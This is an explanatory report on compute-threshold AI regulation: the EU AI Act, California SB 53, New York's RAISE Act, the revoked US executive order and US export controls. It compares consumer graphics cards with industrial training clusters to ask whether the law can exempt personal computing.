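# Can law separate personal computing from industrial-scale AI development?

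## What would the law be separating?

Since 2023, governments have drafted rules that apply only to AI models created with more than a set amount of computing power. The European Union adopted such a rule in 2024; the United States had one in a presidential order that the next president revoked. One advantage of these rules, according to the law-journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, is that they can single out the most powerful systems and spare small companies, universities and individual researchers.

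That promise depends on a boundary between personal computing and industrial AI development that a law can define and officials can apply. The two differ enormously in scale, but they share chips, software and often models.

### Training, fine-tuning and inference

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, with instructions for combining them with what a user types in. In pre-training, the developer's computers process an enormous amount of data, mostly from public sources, and adjust the parameters until the model predicts that data well. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, so that the model follows instructions or does a particular job better. Inference is using the finished model to calculate an answer to a prompt. One answer takes far less computation than training did, but a company with hundreds of millions of users can use more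 computation for inference in total than for training.

Engineers count this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, just as a car's distance is measured in miles and its speed in miles per hour. The totals are so large that they are written as powers of ten: 10²⁶ FLOP is ten times 10²⁵ and ten thousand times 10²².

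There is no agreed standard for what counts toward the total. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, while the EU's law also counts fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. The choice matters because developers run many experiments before the final run. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates that final runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's development compute in 2024.

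The chips that do this work descend from graphics processors, which draw video games by doing many simple calculations at once. A leading developer connects tens or hundreds of thousands of them into a cluster so that they can work together on one job. Many proposals for governing AI depend on the authorities knowing where the large clusters are. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that newer methods of training on scattered hardware have weakened this assumption.

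Personal computing already includes running models trained at industrial scale. A home computer is far too slow to pre-train a leading model, but it can do inference and some fine-tuning. Some developers publish their models' parameters, and anyone can download and run these open-weight models. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released this way, took an estimated 10²⁵ FLOP or more to train. At four bits per parameter, its 405 billion parameters fill about 200 gigabytes, which is the memory of seven top-end gaming cards.

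### Why regulators count compute

What regulators care about is what a model can do, and nobody can test a model that does not yet exist. Compute is available earlier. A developer has to have it, can estimate it before training starts, and can document it afterwards. There are two common ways to work it out, and *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a mid-sized developer's models, uses both. The first starts from the model:

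C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 10 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of data needs about 6 × 10²² FLOP. The second method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip, and U the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice.

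Regulators can infer something about a model's capability from the compute used to develop it because of what researchers call scaling laws. As developers increase compute, along with data and parameters, a model's errors in predicting text it has not seen fall at a fairly regular rate. Practical abilities improve less regularly. Early versions of GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, could barely do arithmetic, but performance jumped at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps result from all-or-nothing scoring. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that this scoring is often appropriate, since the answer to a sum is either right or wrong.

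Training compute is known to understate capability in some cases. GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. Fine-tuning and better prompting can improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, and sometimes more than a twentyfold increase, at a small fraction of the cost. Specialised scientific models can be dangerous even at very modest scale. When researchers set MegaSyn, a drug-design tool, to look for toxic molecules, it found tens of thousands of candidate poisons in under six hours. Each of these cases gives regulators a reason to lower the compute threshold towards the level of machines that individuals own. The article concludes that a threshold should work as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny.

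### The gap in card-years

One way to picture the scale is to ask how long a single gaming card would take. The GeForce RTX 5090, which NVIDIA launched in 2025, is still a current product: Lilly (2026), in *Is The GeForce RTX 5090 Really Discontinued?*, reports a denial from the company that it has dropped the card. The specifications from NVIDIA give it a peak of 209.5 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Real training runs achieve perhaps 30 to 40% of peak. At 40%, over the 31.6 million seconds in a year:

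2.095 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 3.16 × 10⁷ ≈ 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP

So 10²² FLOP takes one card about four years, 10²⁵ takes about 3,800 years and 10²⁶ about 38,000, or 40,000 in round numbers.

The largest training run in Epoch AI's public estimates is Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 190,000 card-years. Newer models have probably passed it, but the figures for them are guesses. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's speculation that Mythos took around 10²⁷ FLOP. A comment on the post *My picture of the present in AI* uses the hardware method to estimate 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, based on a cluster running at 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second for three months at 40% utilisation. The two figures are close, but this is weak confirmation because both rest on assumptions about how much hardware a leading company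 has.

Leading developers now probably train in 8-bit arithmetic, at which the gaming card is twice as fast, so a like-for-like comparison would halve the number of card-years. But the card's limited memory makes training harder than that count suggests. Each card holds 32 gigabytes, so storing a model of 671 billion parameters (the size of DeepSeek v3, a Chinese open-weight model) at one byte per parameter takes 21 cards, and training it requires considerably more memory.

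A developer who used consumer graphics cards to reach 10²⁶ FLOP would still be running an industrial-scale project. One RTX 5090 would need about 38,000 years, so finishing in three months would take about 150,000 cards. At their rated 575 watts each, they would draw nearly 90 megawatts. The cheapest listings in the United States passed $5,000 in September 2026, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX 5090 cards are ending up in AI servers in bulk* (2026), which would put the cards alone above $750 million.

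The gap between personal and industrial computing has been growing. The RTX 3090 of 2020 performed 71.2 trillion FLOP per second on the same measure, so the top gaming card became about three times faster in a little over four years. Training compute for leading language models grew about fivefold a year, or roughly a thousandfold over the same period. The sites have grown too. Anthropic and Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle has the capacity of about 700,000 H100s, the NVIDIA chip that analysts use as a unit, or more than three million RTX 5090s. By November 2026, Epoch AI listed another site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, as the largest in the world.

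### Who works in between

If there were only gamers and giant companies, almost any rule would tell them apart. But people work at every scale between the two.

A hobbyist with four RTX 5090s can reach 10²² FLOP in about a year, while drawing about as much power as a large electric heater. That is half the compute at which GPT-3's arithmetic began to improve sharply. A university laboratory with, say, 64 H100s could reach about 8 × 10²³ FLOP in a year if it used them for nothing else. Few laboratories would do this, since students and projects share the machines.

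The start-up is harder to classify. The larger of the two models in *Thomson* took about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 88,000 hours of chip time on NVIDIA's B200, a data-centre chip. That is about a year on ten chips, or less than four days on a thousand. A small company can rent a thousand chips for four days, and so use an industrial facility without owning any part of one.

A network can also pool hardware from many participants, perhaps none of whom operates on an industrial scale. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, more than the world's top 500 supercomputers combined at the time. For AI, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) lists INTELLECT-1, which the company Prime Intellect trained on hardware from scattered contributors, at 6 × 10²² FLOP. The largest such training runs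 used about a thousandth of the compute of Grok 4.

| Amount of training | FLOP | Years on one RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|
| Four gaming cards for about a year | 10²² | 4 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10²² | 23 |
| Larger *Thomson* model | 4.6 × 10²³ | 170 |
| EU threshold | 10²⁵ | 3,800 |
| Threshold in the revoked US order | 10²⁶ | 38,000 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 190,000 |
| Claude Mythos (speculative) | 10²⁷ | 380,000 |

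Many models fall in the middle of this table. Two known models had passed 10²³ FLOP in 2017, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* later counted more than 200. That is probably an undercount, since Epoch AI warns that the number of published models at this level could easily be four times its projections. A threshold at 10²³ would divide a large population of small firms and research groups, while few developers are near 10²⁶.

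### What a legal line can measure

Compute is only one possible basis for a rule. Laws that separate the small or private version of an activity from the large or commercial one generally rely on one or more of six measures.

| Measure | Everyday example | A version for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Many airports refuse bottles over 100 ml in hand luggage | Duties begin above a set number of FLOP |
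| Purpose | A cook may carry a knife to work, but not to threaten someone | Duties depend on what the model is for |
| Sale or profit | A restaurant needs a food licence; dinner for friends does not | Duties fall on those who sell access to a model |
| Place | Smoking is legal at home and banned in the office | Duties apply in data centres |
| Design of the item | A motorcycle needs a number plate; a bicycle does not | Duties follow data-centre chips and skip gaming cards |
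| Identity of the actor | A pharmacist may dispense drugs that a grocer may not | Duties fall on companies above a certain size |

A limit on quantity seems the simplest way to draw the line, though the drafter must choose what to measure. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of eight proposals for international AI agreements, finds limits on total training FLOP, on FLOP spent after pre-training, and on the processing speed of the hardware. A limit on total FLOP can catch someone who runs a few cards for a long time, while a limit on speed can catch someone who owns many cards and leaves them switched off. The thresholds also vary widely. Among the proposals that set numbers, two begin licensing or monitoring at 10²⁵ FLOP. Another, by Scher and colleagues, begins at 10²² and also sets a hardware limit of 16 H100s, equal to about 76 RTX 5090s. The hobbyist with four cards would reach 10²²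 FLOP in a year, which is a thousandth of the 10²⁵ threshold.

A rule about "training AI" with no quantitative threshold would cover people playing video games. NVIDIA's Neural Radiance Cache, a feature for rendering realistic light, trains tiny neural networks on the player's own graphics card during the game. A rule based on purpose would exempt the player, but purpose is hard to observe from outside, and the same card can run a game in the evening and fine-tune a model overnight.

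Design is easier to inspect, since an official can read a label, but products with different labels may differ little. TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration* describes a professional card, listed at $17,999, that has 52 gigabytes more memory than the RTX 5090 but the same processor configuration. The RTX 5090, a gaming card, launched at $1,999. TweakTown reports that gaming cards are going into AI servers in bulk, and a rule based on design would treat those servers as gaming equipment. A rule based on place would cover them, but it would also cover a hobbyist who rents a data-centre chip for a weekend. Rules based on identity or profit would be hard to apply to the volunteer network, which may have no owner and nothing to sell.

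### Exemptions and rights

A rule may leave a person alone because of an exemption or because of a right. An exemption is something the rule-maker chose to leave out of the rule and can later put back. A right limits the rule-maker, so that no rule may reach the protected activity. For example, a town council may let residents build a small garden shed without a permit, and the next council may end that exemption. But if the constitution forbids the police to search the shed without a warrant, neither council can remove that protection.

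A compute threshold gives home users an exemption. The European Commission can raise or lower the EU's threshold without a new act of parliament. The case for exempting gaming cards also rests on weighing costs and benefits. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on building compliance controls into AI chips, considers exempting powerful consumer chips, requiring their registration, or banning their sale to consumers. It favours exemption on the grounds that anyone buying up a large share of the supply would be conspicuous, recalling cards already in homes would be impractical, and restrictions would probably cost more in administration and lost trade than they gained. These grounds are reasonable, but they depend on current market conditions, and a change such as the bulk purchase of gaming cards for AI servers could lead a regulator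 to reconsider. An exemption that an ordinary majority can repeal is still only an exemption, even if the legislature calls it a right.

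## Do today's AI laws reach anyone's home computer?

Two major AI laws now in force, the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, put duties on developers whose models exceed a certain amount of training compute. Neither requires anyone to register a home computer or get permission to train a model on it. A similar law in New York takes effect on 1 January 2027. The American thresholds are far out of a home user's reach. One gaming card would take about 38 years to reach the EU's lowest threshold for a newly trained model, but a person who rented a hundred H100s could cross it in about a month.

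### The EU's two thresholds

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other developers' products. The Act gives no FLOP figure for this category, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset takes roughly this much computation.

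The figure is only an indicator. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and in exceptional cases a model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP can qualify if it is versatile enough. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they do not bind developers or the courts.

According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the Commission first proposed a threshold of 10²² FLOP, which the hobbyist with four gaming cards could reach. After a public consultation, it raised the threshold to 10²³, on the grounds that its examples of models below that figure came from academic groups and research non-profits, which the Act was not meant for. The final text came less than three months after the consultation opened. The change gave hobbyists a tenfold margin, but the Commission could remove it about as quickly, since it plans to review the guidelines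 as technology and the market change.

The duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. An individual can be a provider, even of a free model. But the Act counts only commercial activity as supply to the market, and the Commission's Blue Guide, its general manual on EU product rules, treats occasional supplies by hobbyists as non-commercial in principle. Someone who uploads one model for fun therefore probably has no duties, though someone who regularly releases models to attract paying clients might. A person who trains a model at home and keeps it there has not placed it on the market.

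The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the main duties of those who do count as providers: keeping technical documentation, giving information to businesses that build on the model, adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. A provider who releases the model under a free and open-source licence, publishes its parameters and earns nothing from it can skip the documentation, but still needs the copyright policy and the summary, which one person could manage. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers who do not comply.

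The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Open-source developers are not exempt. A provider can argue that its model is less capable than the compute suggests. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if it is as capable as the most advanced models. A small developer who found a way to train such a model with much less compute could therefore face the full set of duties.

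### Fine-tuning someone else's model

Few people pre-train models at home, but many fine-tune them. Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Even then, the provider's duties cover only the modification.

Llama 3.1 405B took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and a third of that would take one RTX 5090 more than 1,200 years. If someone modifying a model cannot find out how much compute the original took, the guidelines use a third of the relevant threshold instead. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives this as a third of 10²³ FLOP for general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for those with systemic risk. The lower figure would take one RTX 5090 about 13 years, but a university laboratory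 with 64 H100s could reach it in two weeks.

Ordinary fine-tuning is nowhere near this. By the usual formula, training a model of 8 billion parameters on 10 million tokens takes

6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 10⁷ ≈ 4.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

An RTX 5090 running at 40% of its peak speed would finish the job in about an hour and a half. The hobbyist could repeat it almost 70,000 times before reaching a third of 10²³ floating-point operations.

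### How personal is "purely personal"?

The AI Act also exempts individuals from the duties of "deployers", its word for users, when they use an AI system for a "purely personal non-professional activity". For example, deployers must normally disclose that a deepfake is artificial, but someone who makes one for a family party does not have to. The exemption does not cover providers, such as a person who trains a model and supplies it to others.

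EU data-protection law has long had a similarly worded exemption for "purely personal or household" activity, and European judges have read it narrowly. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, considered its limits in two cases about people at home.

In 1998 Bodil Lindqvist, a volunteer in a Swedish parish, used her home computer to make web pages for people preparing for confirmation. The pages described 18 colleagues with mild humour and mentioned that one had injured her foot. She removed them when she learned that some of the colleagues objected, but Swedish prosecutors charged her anyway. In 2003 the European Court of Justice held that the household exemption in EU data protection law covers only private and family life, and that publishing information to an unlimited number of people on the internet falls outside it, even when the publisher is unpaid.

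František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, put a camera under the eaves of his house after attackers repeatedly broke his windows. It also filmed the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. The recording helped the police identify two suspects, one of whom challenged its legality. The Court ruled in 2014 that filming even partly in a public space is not a "purely" personal activity, although a court could still consider his interest in protecting his family and property.

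Neither case was about AI, and the AI Act's wording is not identical. If the Court followed the same reasoning, asking a chatbot for help with a letter to a relative would be personal, but posting deepfakes on a public page would not, even if the person made no money from it. The consequences of losing the exemption would be modest. The person would take on a user's duties, such as labelling the deepfake, but would not become a provider. The cases matter more for future laws. If a legislature banned unlicensed training except for "purely personal" purposes, a hobbyist who published the result, or lent a graphics card to a shared project, could easily fall outside the exemption.

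### California and New York

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material changes (statute reproduced in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

SB 53 binds only a "frontier developer", defined as a person who has trained or begun training a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" compute above the threshold. It therefore covers a company that used 10²⁶ operations to train a model, but not a home user who downloads that model and fine-tunes it with another 10¹⁸, even though the fine-tuned model is itself above the threshold.

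Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, covering, for example, its intended uses and the languages it supports. It must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and may not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers, whose revenue together with that of their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year, must also publish and follow a safety framework and report regularly on the risks of using their own models internally. Only they face the law's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A new laboratory with billions of dollars in investment and no sales would have the lighter duties and would not face the penalty.

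California's lawmakers narrowed their bill before passing it. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, records that they raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold. They also removed the Attorney General's power to change by regulation which developers the law covers. The state's Department of Technology now recommends changes each year, but only the legislature can make them. This protects small developers better than the EU's arrangement does, because extending the law to them would take a public vote in the legislature. The protection is not permanent, and the legislature stated in the law's findings that models from smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in future and that "additional legislation may be needed".

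New York's RAISE Act now closely resembles California's SB 53. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The original defined large developers by their spending on compute, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment defines them by revenue instead. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same thresholds as SB 53, 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue, but gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident.

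*NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a guide from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, says that companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers. That definition also excludes a person who runs an open-weight model at home.

### The revoked federal order

The 10²⁶ figure in both state laws appeared earlier in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required companies to tell the federal government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousandth of the general figure. A laboratory with 64 H100s could perform 10²³ operations in under seven weeks.

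The order also had a threshold for hardware. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster had to report its location and total power, whether or not they had trained anything on it. This expressly included individuals, but the cluster had to be in a single data centre, have a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and be capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. That would take about 480,000 RTX 5090s at their 16-bit speed, far more than anyone has at home.

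The two thresholds complemented each other. A cluster at the hardware threshold, running at 40% of its peak, would take about a month to reach 10²⁶ operations, so the government could have learned of the machines before anyone used them for a training run of that size. But a company could have stayed below the hardware threshold by dividing its chips between two buildings.

### Bills and proposals

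Newer proposals focus on how the largest companies use their compute. On 7 December 2026, California state senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, whose sponsors include the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that developers would have to publish monthly accounts of how they divide their compute between safety research and more capable models, and that independent evaluators would check them.

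The bill would also limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes a cap on the share of a company's compute that could be used for this work, and a waiting period before a company could use a new model to train others. The Office of Emergency Services would adjust both limits every quarter. The office could also delay internal use of models that automate AI research, but only after making formal findings and considering less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

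Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories but did not name them. The definition of those laboratories matters more here than in SB 53, because a cap on a share of compute could apply to a developer of any size. Someone who spends every evening using one model to improve another on a single graphics card devotes 100% of their compute to that work. Reports of the bill's introduction give no FLOP threshold, and the legislature has not yet considered the bill.

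There is no federal equivalent. A draft federal bill appeared in June 2026, but by December, as White notes, Congress still seemed unable to compromise on AI safety rules. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined possible legislation for frontier laboratories in the November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block dangerous training runs, and make laboratories wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

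### Compute at several sites or from several owners

The table compares the numerical thresholds. The last two columns show whether a developer could avoid each one by spreading the work across several places or using hardware owned by several people.

| Rule | Threshold | Years on one RTX 5090 | Counts several sites together? | Counts several owners together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, modified model (original's compute unknown) | 3.3 × 10²² FLOP | 13 | Yes | Yes, for one modifier |
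| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ FLOP | 38 | Yes | Yes, for one model |
| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,800 | Yes | Yes, for one model |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | 38,000 | Yes | If one person uses it all |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | 38,000 | Yes | Also if a group acts in concert |
| Executive Order 14110, biological models (revoked) | 10²³ operations | 38 | Yes | Unclear |
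| Executive Order 14110, other models (revoked) | 10²⁶ operations | 38,000 | Yes | Unclear |
| Executive Order 14110, clusters (revoked) | 10²⁰ operations per second | About 480,000 cards at once | No | Only in one data centre |

Current AI laws count the compute that goes into a model, wherever the chips are. If one company rents or borrows all the chips, it doesn't matter who owns them, because that company has used the compute.

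Responsibility is harder to assign when many people train a model together. In the EU, the Commission's guidelines usually treat the coordinator of a joint project as the provider. California's SB 53 does not define "person", so it is unclear whether the law applies to a loose network. New York's definition includes a "group of persons acting in concert", which could make a network of volunteers a single frontier developer. The definition does not settle whether each volunteer would then be responsible for the group's duties, or whether leaving a program running overnight counts as acting in concert.

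Training done in sequence is easier to divide between companies. Suppose one company trains an open-weight model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and an unrelated company adds 2 × 10²⁵. The finished model took more than 10²⁶ operations, but neither company used that many, so neither is a frontier developer under the wording of either state law. In the EU, the first company would already be well above the systemic-risk threshold. The second would not become a provider, because it would have added less than a third of the original compute.

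New York's group definition is the most likely way for one of these laws to reach a home computer, but only if volunteers can train a model large enough to meet the state's compute threshold. The biggest decentralised training runs so far have used about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is five times the EU's threshold for general-purpose models but only 0.5% of New York's.

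## How do export controls treat consumer hardware and small amounts?

Export controls apply to hardware, unlike the AI laws in force, which count the computation that goes into a model. The United States has used export controls for decades to keep powerful computers from rival states while letting shops sell ordinary ones almost everywhere. A traveller can usually take a personal computer abroad without a licence, but the fastest gaming cards now fall under the same rules as some AI chips.

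Under *Part 734* of the export regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces, every item in the United States is "subject to" the regulations, including a gaming computer in a bedroom. That status creates no duty by itself. A licence is required only when someone sends a controlled item to certain places or people, so an owner needs no permission to run a computer at home.

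### A small share of a foreign product

The regulations also apply to American parts built into foreign products. A foreign company that uses controlled US components may need a US licence to sell its product to a third country. The product is exempt under a de minimis rule if controlled US content makes up 25% or less of its value. The limit is 10% for sales to a few heavily sanctioned countries, such as Iran and North Korea.

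Suppose a German company sells a scientific instrument for $20,000, and $3,000 of that is the value of US components that need a licence for the destination:

3,000 ÷ 20,000 = 15%

The instrument is exempt if it goes to a country under the 25% rule, but not if it goes to Iran. The company has to do this calculation itself. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 2 to Part 734—Guidelines for De Minimis Rules*, it starts with the export classification of each US component. The company can skip the calculation if the finished product needs no licence for its destination.

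The number of sales makes no difference because the rule measures a proportion. The company could sell a thousand instruments containing $3 million of controlled components in total, and each would still be at 15%. The customs exemption for cheap parcels is also called de minimis, but it depends on a shipment's value.

The limit is zero for some goods, including certain equipment for making advanced chips. It is also zero for foreign-made computers that exceed a set performance level, contain controlled US semiconductors and are going to particular countries. A separate rule covers some goods that foreign factories make with American technology or software, even if the goods contain no American parts. This rule matters for AI because factories in Taiwan make most of the leading chips.

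### Belongings and consumer devices

People leaving the United States can take their belongings under an exception for baggage. The eCFR's *§ 740.14 Baggage (BAG)* allows "usual and reasonable kinds and quantities" of household goods and of tools for the traveller's job or hobby. The traveller or an immediate family member must own the items and must not intend to sell them. Someone on a temporary trip must also bring back anything not used up abroad.

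The exception limits a traveller to three firearms per trip but sets no number for computers. The "usual and reasonable" standard is more flexible than a fixed number, since a video editor may need more equipment than a tourist, but travellers have to guess what a customs officer will accept. One desktop computer is plainly a personal belonging, and forty identical graphics cards in a suitcase are probably stock for sale.

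A second exception covers consumer electronics sent to sanctioned countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Cuba* (2009) created it for donated devices, including some computers and mobile phones. The agency's *Cuba* (2015) removed the donation requirement, as part of a package meant partly to improve the flow of information to and among Cubans. The exception now also applies to Belarus, Russia and Syria.

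The current *§ 740.19 Consumer Communications Devices (CCD)* in the eCFR defines a consumer item by how people buy and install it. Retailers must sell it to the public from stock without restriction, and the user must be able to install it without substantial help from the supplier. An RTX 5090 would pass both tests, but the exception covers only certain products, and it includes graphics accelerators only if they are not on the US control list. Even those may go only to Cuba or Syria under the exception. Eligibility also depends on the recipient, since many senior officials in Cuba, Russia and Belarus cannot receive anything under the exception.

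The eCFR's *§ 740.2 Restrictions on all License Exceptions* lets the Bureau protect national security or foreign policy interests by revising, suspending or revoking any license exception, including these two, without notice. Officials can also order back a shipment that is already on its way.

### Computer speed limits, 1991 to 2006

In the 1990s, the United States controlled computers by their theoretical speed, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The formula gave more credit for calculations on longer numbers. It multiplied a processor's speed by

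L = 1/3 + W/96

where W was the length of the numbers in bits. An operation on 64-bit numbers counted as one, and an operation on 32-bit numbers counted as two-thirds. The formula then combined the scores of the processors in a machine, usually at a discount.

In 1991 the official definition of a supercomputer was 195 MTOPS. The government raised it to 1,500 in 1994. From January 1996, it sorted countries into four tiers. Close allies could buy almost anything, and countries such as Iran and North Korea almost nothing. Most of the disputes concerned Tier 3, about 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel. Successive presidents raised the speed above which exports to these countries needed a licence:

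| Date of change | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The limit for civilian buyers rose 27-fold in six years and the limit for military buyers rose 95-fold, but the rules still restricted sales of a desktop computer. A 1997 law required exporters to notify the Commerce Department ten days before shipping any machine above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country, and to apply for a licence if another agency objected. President Clinton announced in July 1999 that this threshold would rise to 6,500 MTOPS, but the law gave Congress 180 days to review the change. Apple introduced the Power Mac G4 at the end of August, during that review. Its faster versions exceeded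 2,000 MTOPS, so Apple faced restrictions on selling them in Tier 3 countries until January 2000.

In a television advertisement, Apple showed tanks surrounding the computer and claimed that the US government had classified it as a weapon. This was an exaggeration, since the regulations treated the G4 as a civilian product with possible military uses, and Americans could buy one freely. But the episode showed how quickly a limit meant for supercomputers could come to cover a computer for graphic designers. A six-month review was slow when a new generation of processors appeared every year or two.

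### Clusters of ordinary machines

Raising the limit kept desktop computers out of the rules, but buyers could still combine them. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the controls on individual computers were ineffective because a country could buy many machines below the limit and link them into a cluster that exceeded it. The office also considered MTOPS an outdated measure of what a computer could do, and recommended that the government bring in experts to find other ways of protecting national security.

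Each increase in the limit therefore spared more office computers but also let buyers assemble a powerful cluster from fewer machines. A lower limit would have covered more of the machines that could be used in a cluster, but it would also have required licenses for computers that millions of people used and that foreign companies could also sell. No single limit could avoid both problems, because the regulations measured each machine separately, while the security risk came from what a buyer could do with all of them together.

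In April 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with Adjusted Peak Performance, measured in weighted teraflops (trillions of operations per second). It counts only arithmetic on numbers of at least 64 bits, and gives processors built to work on long rows of numbers three times the weight of others. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops. An old version of the de minimis rule for foreign-made computers, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.4 De minimis U.S. content*, also has 0.75, while another version, *Sec. 734.4 De minimis U.S. content*, has 8.0. Today's rule refers to the control list instead of giving a number, so officials can change the limit in one place.

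The new measure still applied to individual machines, so it left out the combined power of many machines connected together. The best-known example is the Condor Cluster, a supercomputer that the US Air Force's research laboratory in Rome, New York, built in 2010 by connecting more than 1,700 PlayStation 3 consoles with some conventional servers and graphics processors. It cost about $2 million and had a peak speed of around 500 trillion operations per second, which made it one of the fastest computers in the world. About five RTX 5090s now match that peak speed in 32-bit arithmetic.

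Condor also showed the limits of consumer hardware. Each console had only 256 megabytes of main memory and an ordinary network connection, so the machine suited jobs that engineers could divide into nearly independent pieces, such as processing radar images. The Air Force also depended on the early consoles' ability to run the Linux operating system, which Sony removed in a 2010 software update. The laboratory could skip the update on its existing consoles, but broken ones became harder to replace.

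### Chips "not designed or marketed" for data centres

Since October 2022, US export controls have also covered AI chips specifically. A revision in October 2023 set the main measure, total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits

A chip's TPP is the highest score it achieves in any number format. NVIDIA's H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Multiplying by the number of bits prevents a chip from scoring higher just by using shorter numbers, which it can usually process faster.

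A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is on the control list, whatever its purpose. Some slower chips are also on the list because they have a high performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without this second test, a buyer could have combined many small, efficient chips to replace one large chip. The Bureau added it to try to prevent this without counting each customer's purchases.

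The density test would have covered many gaming cards, so the government excluded chips that have a total score below 4,800 and are "not designed or marketed" for data centres. A gaming chip below that score can therefore have any density.

NVIDIA's RTX 4090, then the fastest gaming card, scored about 5,285, which was above the limit. NVIDIA stopped selling it in mainland China and introduced the RTX 4090D there at the end of 2023. The new card had 11% fewer processing cores and scored about 4,707, which was 2% below the limit. It ran most games only slightly more slowly than the RTX 4090.

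The exclusion made a large difference for the 4090D. NVIDIA also sells a data-centre card, the L40, based on the same chip design. The L40's TPP is about 2,900, well below the 4090D's, but exporting it to China required a licence because NVIDIA marketed it for data centres. The rules therefore restricted only the slower card. That can make sense if the L40 is easier to install in large numbers, but it is hard to justify by the amount of computation each card can do.

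| Product | Main market | TPP (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| L40 | Data centres | 2,900 |
| RTX 5080 | Gaming | 3,600 |
| RTX 5090, laptop version | Gaming | 3,650 |
| RTX 4090D | Gaming, China | 4,707 |
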